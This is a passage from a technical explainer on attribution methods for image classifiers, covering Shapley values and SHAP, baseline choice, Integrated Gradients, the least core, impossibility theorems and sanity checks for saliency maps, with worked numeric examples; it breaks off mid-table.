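Occlusion gives different numbers for the same classifier. Hiding only the head lowers the output by 0.5 and hiding only the tag lowers it by 0.4. These add up to 0.9, but the two regions together raise the output by only 0.8. Showing only the head raises the output by 0.4 and showing only the tag raises it by 0.3, for a total of 0.7. The remaining 0.1 appears only when both are visible, and the Shapley value gives half of it to each. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that every combination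 of players, here image regions, shares its surplus equally among its members.

When a picture contains two dogs, the Shapley value also credits both, while occlusion can miss them. If either dog alone raises the output from 0.1 to 0.9 and adding the second changes nothing, each dog gets 0.4.

Czarnecki and colleagues also list the four axioms that Lloyd Shapley used to characterise his rule. The axioms apply when the output with nothing visible is zero, and subtracting $v(\text{none})$ from every output ensures this.

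- Efficiency: the scores add up to the value of all players together. For images, this is completeness.
- Null player: a region that never changes the output, whatever else is visible, gets zero, as the sky does above.
- Symmetry: two regions that always add the same amount get the same score.
- Additivity: if one adds up the outputs of two models, the scores add up as well.

Lundberg and Lee proved a similar result for methods that explain a prediction as a sum of scores for the features present. One of their conditions, consistency, is that a region's score must not fall when the model changes so that the region adds at least as much to the output as before, whichever other regions are present. Only Shapley values meet this condition while also satisfying completeness and giving missing features a score of zero.

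The theorem is a strong argument for SHAP over other ways of dividing the same total, but it applies only once $v$ is fixed. Someone still has to choose the regions, the output and what replaces the hidden pixels, and the axioms don't help with these choices. The choice of output matters, for example, when an ensemble sums the logits of two classifiers. The ensemble's Shapley values for the logits are then the sums of the two classifiers' values, but this generally isn't true for the probabilities.

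### SHAP's partition explainer

Three regions require eight runs of the classifier, and each additional region doubles that number. Twenty regions require more than a million runs. If each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image were its own region, the number of runs would have 15,105 digits. Sampling a few orders at random doesn't help much at this scale, since a single order needs one run per pixel.

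Lundberg and Lee found a shortcut through LIME. They showed that its regression on partly hidden copies of the image yields Shapley values if a copy with $k$ of $M$ regions visible gets the weight

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

With 20 regions, Kernel SHAP gives a weight of 0.05 to a copy that shows or hides only one region, and about 0.000001 to a copy that shows ten. It gives infinite weight to the fully visible and fully hidden images, which forces the regions' scores to add up to the difference between the model's outputs for those two images. Kernel SHAP works with a sample of copies, but someone still has to divide the image into a manageable number of regions first.

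For images, the SHAP software offers a partition explainer, which finds its regions as it runs. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure.

1. Run the classifier on the full image and on one with everything hidden.
2. Cut the image in half along its longer side.
3. Measure how much each half adds when the other half is hidden and when it is visible, and average the two.
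4. Take the piece with the highest total score and cut it in half as well. Measure each part with its neighbour hidden and visible, in every setting in which the explainer measured the larger piece.
5. Repeat step 4 until the budget of classifier runs is used up, then spread the score of each remaining rectangle evenly over its pixels.

In symbols, let a rectangle $T$ consist of the halves $T_1$ and $T_2$, let pixel $i$ lie in $T_1$, and let $Q$ be whatever else is visible. The score of the pixel is then

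$$\Omega_i(Q, T) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q \cup T_2,\, T_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q,\, T_1)$$

The SHAP documentation calls the results Owen values, after a version of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. A contributor on GitHub has argued that they should be called Winter values, because the groups are nested in several levels.

The partition explainer's results can differ from Shapley values. Suppose a picture has three identical dogs, any one of which raises the output from 0 to 1. The Shapley value of each dog is 1/3. If the explainer's first cut, down the middle of the picture, leaves one dog on the left and two on the right, each half gets 1/2, so the left dog gets 1/2 and the others get 1/4 each. On a map, the left dog would look twice as important as either of the others because of where the middle of the picture is. Grouping also has an advantage, according to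 the documentation. When a group contains features that usually occur together, the group's total doesn't depend on how the classifier behaves when the explainer separates them. In the example, the right half gets 1/2 regardless of how that value is divided between its two dogs.

With evenly nested pieces, the number of model runs grows with the square of the number of features instead of doubling with each one. Treating every pixel as a feature would still take about 2.5 billion runs. SHAP's *Explain ResNet50 ImageNet classification using Partition explainer* recommends only 300 to 500.

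Such a budget produces only a coarse map if the explainer spreads its cuts evenly. Each cut takes two runs for every setting of the surroundings. Cutting the whole image into 16 equal rectangles takes about 170 runs, and cutting it into 32 takes about 680. On a 224-pixel image, the 16 rectangles are 56 pixels wide. The explainer concentrates its cuts near the highest scores, so the map is finer there and coarser elsewhere. In the SHAP example, a comment refers to 500 runs but the code uses only 100, so anyone who copies it gets a coarser map than the accompanying text recommends.

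Rectangles also cut across objects, so Rashid and colleagues replace them with regions that follow the colours of the image. Gu and colleagues consider Shapley-style methods only moderately faithful and attribute this to the approximations those methods use. They developed a competing search method, so they have an interest in the comparison.

When SHAP hides part of an image, it has to fill that part with other pixel values. Its documentation lists fixed values supplied by the user, a blur, and two forms of inpainting, which fill a gap using the pixels around it. Inpainting leaves no conspicuous grey box, but it can restore what it was supposed to remove. If SHAP hides a small patch in the middle of a dog's plain brown flank, inpainting fills the gap with brown, the classifier's output hardly changes, and the patch seems to contribute nothing in that comparison.

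### The baseline changes the answer

Suppose a detector for dark spots looks at one pixel and computes $f(x) = 1 - x$, where 0 is black and 1 is white. If the pixel is black, the output is 1. With a black baseline, the pixel matches the baseline and gets a score of 0. With a white baseline, the output rises from 0 to 1, so the pixel gets a score of 1. With a mid-grey baseline, it gets 0.5. Only one score satisfies completeness when there is a single pixel, so Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value agree for each baseline.

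*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a black image as the baseline for object recognition. The baseline should have an output near zero, so that users can read the scores as shares of the output itself, and it should contain no signal. A low output alone isn't enough. Someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its elephant score is zero, and traces of that photograph could then appear in the map for "elephant". Random noise also contains no objects, but the paper notes that a black baseline may show edges more cleanly.

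These criteria are sensible for photographs of objects, but the dark-spot detector fails both because its output is highest for a black image. Medical images can raise a similar problem. The same paper applied Integrated Gradients with a black baseline to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The edges of lesions got positive scores and their interiors negative ones, which the paper interprets as a sign that the network focuses on the boundary. But a doctor would more naturally compare a lesion with healthy tissue than with darkness. A baseline in the colour of healthy tissue might give the interior a different score, perhaps a positive one.

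An image that looks empty to a person may not be neutral for the classifier. The SHAP example prints the base values for one of its photographs, which are the classifier's outputs with the whole image hidden. One of the 1,000 classes has a base value of 0.20, although an even spread would give each class 0.001. In a map for that class, the region scores would explain only the rise or fall from 0.20.

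Averaging over several baselines makes the result less dependent on one colour, but someone still has to choose the set. Averaging the scores from a black and a white baseline gives the dark spot 0.5, the same score as a grey baseline. Showing both maps, each labelled with its baseline, would be more informative. If the maps agree, the choice between the two baselines matters little for that image.

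### Shifting every pixel value

The choice of baseline can also enter a map unnoticed, through the way the software encodes pixels. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested this on MNIST with two networks that were identical except for one adjustment. The first network received pixel values between 0 and 1. The second received the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that its values ranged from −1 to 0. To compensate, Kindermans and colleagues changed the constant terms in the first layer. A unit that computed $w^T x + b$ now computes

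$$w^T(x + m) + (b - w^T m) = w^T x + b$$

where $m$ is the shift. From this point on, the two networks do exactly the same calculation. Both were 98.3 percent accurate, and they gave the same output for every digit.

Gradient maps and Guided Backpropagation gave identical maps for both networks. Gradient times input did not, because the input had changed. The result for Integrated Gradients depended on the baseline. When Kindermans and colleagues used the darkest pixel value in the dataset, the maps were the same, but with a baseline of zeros they differed. In the dark-spot detector, for example, the new encoding changes a black pixel to −1 and the detector to $f(x) = -x$. A baseline of zero used to mean black and now means white, so the score of the spot changes from 0 to 1.

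They then shifted the images by a checkerboard pattern instead of a uniform value, and again adjusted the first layer so that the outputs stayed the same. The Integrated Gradients maps showed the checkerboard for every baseline they tried, including the one with the lowest pixel value. They also used a hand-drawn cat to construct a shift that planted a chosen pattern in the gradient times input map of a digit.

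The test changes the image but not the baseline. If the checkerboard is added to the baseline too, the difference $x - x'$ stays the same, the path runs through equivalent images, and Integrated Gradients returns the original map. The test is therefore weaker evidence against the formula than against treating the baseline as a technical default. Describing the baseline only as "zero" gives a reader little information, because many image pipelines subtract an average colour before the image reaches the network, and zero then means that average colour, not black. A user can avoid confusing the two by viewing the baseline as a picture.

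### Images unlike anything in training

Computing Shapley values requires running the classifier on images with parts hidden, such as a dog's head on a black background. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* warns that some of these images may be very different from anything the network saw in training, and speculates that this could produce artefacts in the scores. A drop in the output may then mean that the hidden region mattered, or that the blacked-out area disrupted the classification. Integrated Gradients instead runs the network on dimmed copies of the whole photograph. These look more like underexposed pictures, although the darkest ones are unusual too.

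Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP avoids strange images in principle. They define the value of a set of visible regions as a conditional expectation,

$$v(S) = E[f(z) \mid z_S]$$

which is the classifier's average output over all images that agree with the original in the visible regions. If only a dog's head is visible, one averages over images in which that head has a plausible body and background. Few users can compute this, so Lundberg and Lee simplify it in two steps. They first assume that the features are independent, which allows the hidden parts to come from any training image, even one of a car. Then they assume that the model is linear, which allows one average image to replace the many samples. Neighbouring pixels are anything but independent, so the first step brings the strange images back.

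One remedy is to keep the conditional expectation and estimate it properly, for example by using a generative model to fill the hidden regions with plausible content. The classifier then receives only realistic images. The opposing view is that hiding a region is a causal intervention on the classifier's input, so the replacement should not depend on the rest of the image.

To see how the two rules differ, suppose half of the training images show a dog, and every dog wears a name tag. The classifier outputs 1 if it finds a dog's head and 0 otherwise, and ignores the tag. The rows give $v$ under each rule.

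| Filling of hidden regions | Nothing visible | Head | Tag | Both | Score of head | Score of tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Independent | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

With conditional filling, a visible tag implies that there is a head, so the tag gets as much credit as the head even though the classifier never uses it. This is consistent with the null-player axiom, which only covers regions that never change $v$, because here the tag changes $v$. Independent filling correctly gives the tag zero credit, but it requires running the classifier on images of tags without dogs. The detector in the example handles these images correctly by assumption, but a trained network could output anything for them.

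Conditional filling is the wrong choice for someone who wants to know whether the classifier reads the tag, because it mixes correlations in the photographs with the model's own behaviour. Independent filling avoids this, but its results are only as reliable as the network's behaviour on odd images. SHAP's inpainting is partly conditional, since it extends the colours of the surrounding pixels but can't supply a dog's body.

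### The least core

Another criticism is that the Shapley value's averaging mixes a region's effect in nearly empty images with its effect in nearly complete ones, even though these can have opposite signs. In *Seeing Through Distractions* (October 2026), Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera study contextual distractors, which are regions that lower the output for a class when added to the rest of the image. A distractor does not necessarily change the predicted label.

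For example, a photograph of a cat might have a coloured marker in the corner. The regions are the cat's head (H), its body (B) and the marker (M). The output is the logit for "cat" minus its value for the empty image.

| Visible regions | None | H | B | M | H, B | H, M | B, M | H, B, M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat logit | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The marker adds 1 to the "cat" logit when it appears alone or with one part of the cat, and subtracts 1 when the whole cat is visible. Its Shapley value is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. The map would show the marker as evidence for "cat", although removing it from the full image would raise the logit.

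Nagarajan and colleagues propose the least core, an older solution from game theory. It keeps completeness but replaces the average with a condition on every combination of regions. The scores of the regions in a set $S$ must together come to at least $v(S)$, minus a tolerance $\varepsilon$ that is as small as possible:

$$\min \varepsilon \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{i \in N} x_i = v(N), \qquad \sum_{i \in S} x_i \ge v(S) - \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } S$$

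In the example, the marker must get at least $1 - \varepsilon$, and the head and body together must get at least $6 - \varepsilon$. The scores must total 5, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least 1. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the marker gets 0 and the head and body together get 5. In general, a region's score can exceed its effect on the complete image by at most $\varepsilon$. The marker's effect is $-1$, so its score can be at most $-1 + 1 = 0$. It loses its credit but doesn't get a negative score.

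Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms, so any other rule that keeps completeness must violate at least one of the other three. In the example, the least core allows the head any score between 2 and 3 as long as the head and body add up to 5, so two regions that play the same role can get unequal scores. Picking a single map requires a further rule. For their tests on natural images, Nagarajan and colleagues used a rule that keeps the scores as equal as possible.

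They trained two classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16, to tell dogs, cats and birds apart, with a red marker on all dog images, 30 percent of cat images and no bird images. The ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. For each classifier, they kept 100 correctly classified cat images in which the marker raised the cat logit when little of the evidence for the cat was visible and lowered it when much of that evidence was visible. The table shows the average score for patches that are at least 40 percent covered by the marker. The Banzhaf value is similar to the Shapley value but gives every combination of other regions the same weight.

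| Classifier | Shapley | Banzhaf | Least core |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.220 | 0.076 | 0.041 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.419 | 0.355 | −0.221 |

The least core gives the marker less credit than the Shapley value does in both classifiers. For ResNet-50, this difference may come largely from how much of the image was visible in the samples, a possibility that Nagarajan and colleagues acknowledge. They estimated both the least core and the Banzhaf value from images in which each patch was visible with a probability of one half, whereas the Shapley value gives more weight to nearly empty and nearly full images. When the least core is compared with the Banzhaf column instead, most of the difference disappears for ResNet-50, but it remains large for the vision transformer.

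They also looked for distractors in ImageNet photographs. In one picture of a stove, the visible parts other than the fire produced a stove logit of 9.00, and adding the fire lowered it to 7.80. Shapley values still gave the fire a total of 3.60, compared with 0.85 under the least core. Across 354 distractors for ResNet-50, the average was 2.34 for Shapley values and 1.26 for the least core, and Shapley values gave the higher score in 82.5 percent of cases. The least core doesn't give lower scores to every kind of region. For 200 randomly chosen regions that affected the output, it averaged 0.84, compared with 0.61 for Shapley values. But its average score for distractors was still clearly positive, and higher than its average for the random regions.

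The fire's Shapley score is calculated correctly, since the fire does help the classifier recognise a stove when little else is visible. A user who wants to know what the classifier would do if the stove were mostly out of view would want the fire to count. But if the question is about this photograph, with all its parts in place, the user has reason to prefer the least core, which limits the influence of nearly empty images that the classifier was not trained on.

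The least core is also harder to compute. Each additional region doubles the number of conditions, and the 49 patches in the ImageNet test produce about 560 trillion, so the researchers had to use a sample of them. They also selected photographs in which the effect of a region changes sign, so the experiments don't show how often this happens in ordinary photographs.

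## What attribution scores allow one to infer

A user may not be able to infer from a correctly computed score what the model would do if the image changed. For example, suppose three classifiers look at two regions, A and B. All three output 1 when both regions are visible and 0 when neither is. When only one region is visible, the AND model outputs 0, the OR model outputs 1, and the sum model outputs 0.5.

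If we reveal the regions one at a time, the second region adds 1 in the AND model, and the first adds 1 in the OR model. Each region comes first in half of the orders, so A and B both get a Shapley value of 0.5 in either model. In the sum model, each region always adds 0.5, so all three maps are identical. But if we hide A, the AND model outputs 0, the OR model still outputs 1, and the sum model outputs 0.5.

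The sum model is the only one in which A's score of 0.5 means that removing A would halve the output. Other methods that have completeness and treat interchangeable regions equally would give the same scores, because two equal scores that add up to 1 must each be 0.5.

### From a score to the effect of a change

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) shows that the difficulty arises even with a single input. Its example is the model $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0 and the output at $x = 1$ is 2, so a person with $x = 1$ gets a Shapley value of 2. Seeing a large positive score, this person might try to raise $x$ further, but that would lower the output, because 2 is the model's maximum.

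In another of their examples, the model multiplies several independent features that each average zero. As in the AND model, the expected output is zero unless every feature is known, so all features get equal shares of the output whatever their values. If two features have the values 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. Adding 0.1 to the first feature raises the output to 1.01, while adding 0.1 to the second raises it to 2.

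In a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times its difference from its average. This is how much the output would fall if the feature were set to its average. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values suit models that add up their features, but can be uninformative about how changing a feature would affect the output of other models.

Merrick and Taly interpret the scores as explaining why the output is $f(x)$ instead of the output for some reference input. This is a reasonable account of the scores' sum, but an individual score doesn't tell a user what changing that feature alone would do, because the Shapley value averages the effect of that change with many others. For example, if a model outputs 1 when an image shows both A and B, and 0 otherwise, adding A changes the output by 0 in an empty image and by 1 in an image that shows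 B. A's score is the average of these, 0.5, although adding A never changes the output by that amount.

The scores also depend on how many features one counts, as Kumar and colleagues show for features that always agree. Suppose someone splits B into two pieces that always occur together in the data, and fills hidden regions conditionally, so that showing either piece restores the other. A's score then falls from 1/2 to 1/3 in the OR model and rises from 1/2 to 2/3 in the AND model, although neither model has changed.

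### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general result about inferences from attribution scores. It concerns a user who wants to know how the output changes when one feature, such as the brightness of a pixel, varies within some range around its present value. The theorem has four premises.

- The class of possible models is rich. Whatever the behaviour within the range, the class contains models that behave this way there and continue in straight pieces outside it. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet this condition.
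- The baseline lies at least partly outside the range. A black baseline usually does, unless the pixel is nearly black itself.
- The method is complete and linear. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.
- The user decides between two hypotheses about the model, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls", and relies only on the scores.

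Bilodeau and colleagues judge the user's rule by two probabilities. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of accepting the second when that one is true. Both refer to the worst case among all models that fit the hypothesis. A user who tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, and one who always picks the second hypothesis gets 0 and 1. Any rule that ignores the scores gives a total of 1, and the theorem states that no rule based on the scores can do better:

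$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

The proof constructs models that behave in opposite ways but have equal attribution scores. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5, the baseline is black (0), and the user cares about values from 0.4 to 0.6. The table gives the outputs of two models at certain pixel values, and each output changes linearly between those values.

| Pixel value | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
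|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising model | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Falling model | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

With only one pixel, completeness fixes the score at 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for both models. A user who answers "rising" with probability $p$ when the score is 0.3 is correct with probability $p$ for one model and $1 - p$ for the other, and these two probabilities sum to 1. For images with many pixels, the proof adds functions of this kind together, and linearity ensures that each pixel keeps its score.

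Conversely, if we change the rising model's output for a black pixel from 0.2 to 0.9, the score becomes −0.4, although the model is unchanged between 0.4 and 0.6.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common tasks. In algorithmic recourse, a person wants to know which change would improve a decision, such as whether raising or lowering a feature would make a loan more likely. The theorem implies that the sign of a score need not give the right direction. The other task is to identify spurious features, which the model should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The user wants to know whether the output changes when the watermark's pixels change, and a score of zero doesn't rule that out. For example, the rising model gets a score of zero if its output for black is 0.5, although it still responds to every change near the pixel's present value. The theorem extends to groups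 of features, so it applies to the whole watermark as well as its individual pixels.

Checking SHAP values on more inputs doesn't necessarily reveal whether a function depends on a feature. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) constructs a function of two features for data that lie on a ring. The function depends on the first feature, but that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of the ring. This is possible because SHAP with independent filling also evaluates the function at combinations of features off the ring, where the researchers could choose outputs that cancel the effect.

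### Does the theorem matter for trained networks?

The theorem is a worst-case result, so one pair of indistinguishable models is enough to prove it. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that any method that reduces a whole model to a few numbers will give some different models the same result. But they show that such a pair exists for whichever difference in behaviour the user wants to detect.

An attribution score can be negative even when raising the input would raise the output, and this can happen often across a family of models. For example, suppose the models have the form $f(x) = ax^2 - x$, where $a$ follows a standard normal distribution, and the baseline has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6. At $x = 1$ and $a = 1$, the output is 0 and the baseline average is 0.6, so the score is −0.6. But the slope is +1, so raising $x$ slightly would raise the output. The same mismatch occurs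 for every $a$ between 0.5 and 2.5, or about 30 percent of the models. This family is made up, so it doesn't show how often training produces networks with the same problem.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tabular, on subjects such as wine and credit applications, and the others were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For 20 test examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and recorded the outputs. For recourse, they checked whether the output was higher on average when the feature increased than when it decreased. For spurious features, they checked whether the output varied more than it did in 80 percent of comparable cases. They then tried to predict the results of both checks from the attribution scores, using 40 different thresholds.

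SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Gradient maps, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, though not reliably. On the three image datasets, every method was close to guessing.

The image results are therefore no evidence that SHAP and Integrated Gradients are worse than the alternatives. The test was also unusually hard for image methods because it concerned individual pixels, and a small change to one pixel may barely affect the output. For images, the researchers used the version of SHAP that hides groups of pixels, so its scores contained little information about any single pixel. A test on whole regions would be closer to how people read saliency maps.

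The theorem concerns changes near the present value, whereas SHAP and Integrated Gradients were designed to compare the image with a baseline. In the pixel example, the score of 0.3 correctly gives the difference between the pixel's present value and black. The theorem is therefore a somewhat unfair test of these methods, but their scores can also fail to show what happens when a feature is replaced with its baseline, as when A is hidden in the AND and OR models.

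The theorem doesn't cover gradient maps, SmoothGrad or LIME, because they are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient always distinguishes sensitive from insensitive models if the range is small enough. The theorem also doesn't cover linear models, because that class isn't rich enough. For SHAP, the proof assumes that hidden features don't depend on the visible ones. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional filling but have not proved it. The theorem does cover the least core, because it is complete and gives the required scores when the model is a sum of one-feature functions.

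*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes another limit. When features are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels are, the same method can rank them differently for models that perform equally well. A ranking from one trained network may therefore reflect which of several equally good solutions training happened to reach.

### Irrelevant features with non-zero scores

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares Shapley values with a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed.

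One example classifier has three features, each 0 or 1. Its output equals $x_2$ if $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3$ if $x_1 = 0$. For the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0. Fixing $x_1$ and $x_2$ guarantees this output, so $x_3$ is irrelevant. If hidden features take both values equally often, $x_3$ still gets a Shapley value of 1/8. All of it comes from cases where $x_1$ is hidden, because $x_1$ could then be 0 and $x_3$ would determine the output.

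In that example, the relevant features still have the largest scores in absolute value, at −3/8 and −1/4. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe a more serious case with two features and these outputs:

| | $x_2 = 0$ | $x_2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 0$ | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | 1 | 1 |

The input is (1, 1). When $x_1$ is 1, the output is 1 whatever $x_2$ is, so only $x_1$ is relevant. But revealing $x_1$ first raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, and revealing it after $x_2$ lowers the average from 1.25 to 1. The two effects cancel, so $x_1$ gets a score of 0 and $x_2$ gets 0.25. Létoffé and colleagues also give an example in which the output varies continuously. For yes-or-no features, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones for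 any number of features.

Attribution scores can be defended on the grounds that they measure something different from logical relevance, so a disagreement between the two isn't an error. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues in reply that a feature that doesn't help explain or change a prediction shouldn't get the largest score. The defence seems right about the mathematics. Both features in the table affect the output somewhere, so the null-player axiom doesn't require a zero for either. Logical relevance is also a demanding standard for images, because it covers every possible combination of pixel values, including pure noise, and a sufficient set may have to contain most of the image. But a user who sees 0 for $x_1$ and 0.25 for $x_2$ will probably try to change the output by changing $x_2$, which has no effect.

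Other defenders point to SHAP's contribution to discoveries in science and business, and to the more than 34,000 citations Lundberg and Lee's paper had received by May 2025. Létoffé and colleagues, who quote recent work making this argument, reply that popularity can't establish rigour and that researchers ought to reassess the main conclusions they drew with SHAP. Neither argument settles the matter, because a score can help someone find a hypothesis worth testing without proving it, and a citation count doesn't distinguish between these uses.

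The critics have become less hostile to Shapley values. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called their use in explanations fundamentally flawed, but *On Correcting SHAP Scores* (2024) traces the problem to the payoff $v$. *The Explanation Game* (2025) would abandon existing SHAP scores, at least where rigour is essential, but keep Shapley's rule with a new payoff. That payoff is 1 if the visible features guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the table above, it gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0.

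Létoffé and colleagues compared these corrected scores with ordinary SHAP scores by measuring how well their top five features agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average agreement was 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers but 0.0 for 20 MNIST digits. Each digit image has 784 pixels, so agreement on the top five is a strict test, and disagreement alone doesn't show which ranking is more useful.

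The correction solves the problem of irrelevant features, but it doesn't distinguish the AND, OR and sum models. Either region alone guarantees an output of 1 in the OR model, while both are needed to guarantee it in the AND and sum models. The corrected scores of A and B are therefore 0.5 in all three.

### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the task first and then run the model on inputs that answer it. For a single feature, they propose testing random values within the range. Suppose the output can't change faster than $L$ per unit of the feature, the range has length $\delta$, and the feature changes the output by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in it. Then $n$ runs detect the effect with a probability of

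$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and never report an effect that doesn't exist. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a single run has a 40 percent chance of finding the effect, and five runs have a 92 percent chance.

The number of model runs needed to test whether features affect the output rises exponentially with the number of features that can vary together. For a ten-pixel watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly 20,000 runs to have an over 90 percent chance of detecting whether changing the pixels by 5 percent can change the output by more than 1 percent.

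Questions about hiding whole regions are much cheaper. For two regions, there are only four possible images:

| Visible regions | AND model | OR model | Sum model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These four runs distinguish the three models and show what each does when either or both regions are hidden. The results hold for this image and this way of filling the hidden regions, so they still depend on the choice of baseline, and the filled images may still be unrealistic. Testing every combination of many regions would take too many runs, but few users need them all. Someone who only wants to know whether the output depends on A while B is visible can compare two runs.

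Calculating exact Shapley values for A and B requires the same four runs. Software that reported the four outputs along with the scores would let users see the difference between the models without any extra runs.

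## Looking right and being faithful to the model

A saliency map is plausible if it highlights what a person expects, and faithful if it agrees with what the model computes. Suppose a classifier recognises horses by a photographer's watermark in the corner and ignores the horse. A map that highlights the watermark is faithful but would look wrong to most viewers, while a map that outlines the horse looks right but is unfaithful. If the classifier does use the horse, the outline can be both plausible and faithful, but the viewer can't see whether it comes from the model or only from the photograph.

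Researchers judged the early methods largely by eye. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes a period when each variant of the gradient map aimed for a clearer picture, with no guarantee that the picture matched the model's reasoning. Satisfying axioms doesn't guarantee a match either. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne et al., 2019) points out that a map with the same score for every pixel can satisfy several axioms, including completeness.

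### Destroying what the network learned

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested a minimal requirement for faithfulness. A map that depends on what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed.

One of their examples was a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, and the network was Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They replaced the output layer's weights with random numbers and recomputed the saliency maps. They then randomised the layers below, block by block, until no trained weights remained. In a separate series, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. They compared the maps by eye and with several similarity scores, including rank correlation, which is 1 if the pixels rank in the same order in both maps and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

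Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed, even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM maps, which sharpen a Grad-CAM map by multiplying it by a Guided Backpropagation map, hardly changed either. The results were similar for smaller networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. However, when compared using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, the ImageNet network's Grad-CAM maps stayed about as close to the original as those of the two guided methods. Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth, so any two of them may get a high similarity score.

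In the Integrated Gradients maps, the bird's outline was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks, but the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. This drop occurred only when they kept the signs of the scores. Suppose four pixels have scores of 4, −3, 2 and −1 in the original map and 4, 3, −2 and −1 after randomisation. The rank correlation is 0.2 with the signs, but 1 without them because the order is then the same. A display that shows only the size of the scores would look identical for both maps.

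The outline remains because calculating each score involves multiplying by the difference between the image and the baseline. With a black baseline, even random gradients produce a speckled digit on an empty background for an MNIST image. Adebayo and colleagues found that the image dominates the product of image and gradient, especially when most of its pixels are zero.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also describes a test in which networks were trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7. The networks learned to match more than 95 percent of the training labels, which they could do only by memorising them, and did no better than guessing on new images. Their Gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially from those of properly trained networks, and their Grad-CAM maps were more fragmented. The Guided Backpropagation maps also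 changed, but still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. In the Integrated Gradients maps, the signs of the attributions were again scrambled but the digit's shape was still visible, so an analyst who saw only the map could think it came from a working classifier.

A method that fails these tests is unsuitable for finding faults in a model, because its maps would look much the same if the model were broken. Passing is much weaker evidence that a method is faithful to the model, since a program that drew new random noise for every network would easily pass.

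### Maps that resemble edge detection

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image, without using a classifier or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps of the same photographs and found that some of the maps looked strikingly similar, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. An edge detector also marks a bird's beak and wing, where many people would expect the evidence for a bird to be. Adebayo and colleagues warn that viewers may mistake such edges for an explanation of the prediction.

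Even the ordinary gradients of an untrained network can show edges. For example, suppose a network's input is a single row of pixels with values 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Each unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_j - x_{j+1})$ from two neighbouring pixels, and the output is the sum of all units. Every unit is active except the one that straddles the edge, where 0.4 − 0.6 is negative. A pixel's gradient is the sum of 2 from its own unit and −1 from the unit to its left, counting only active units.

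| Position in the row | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
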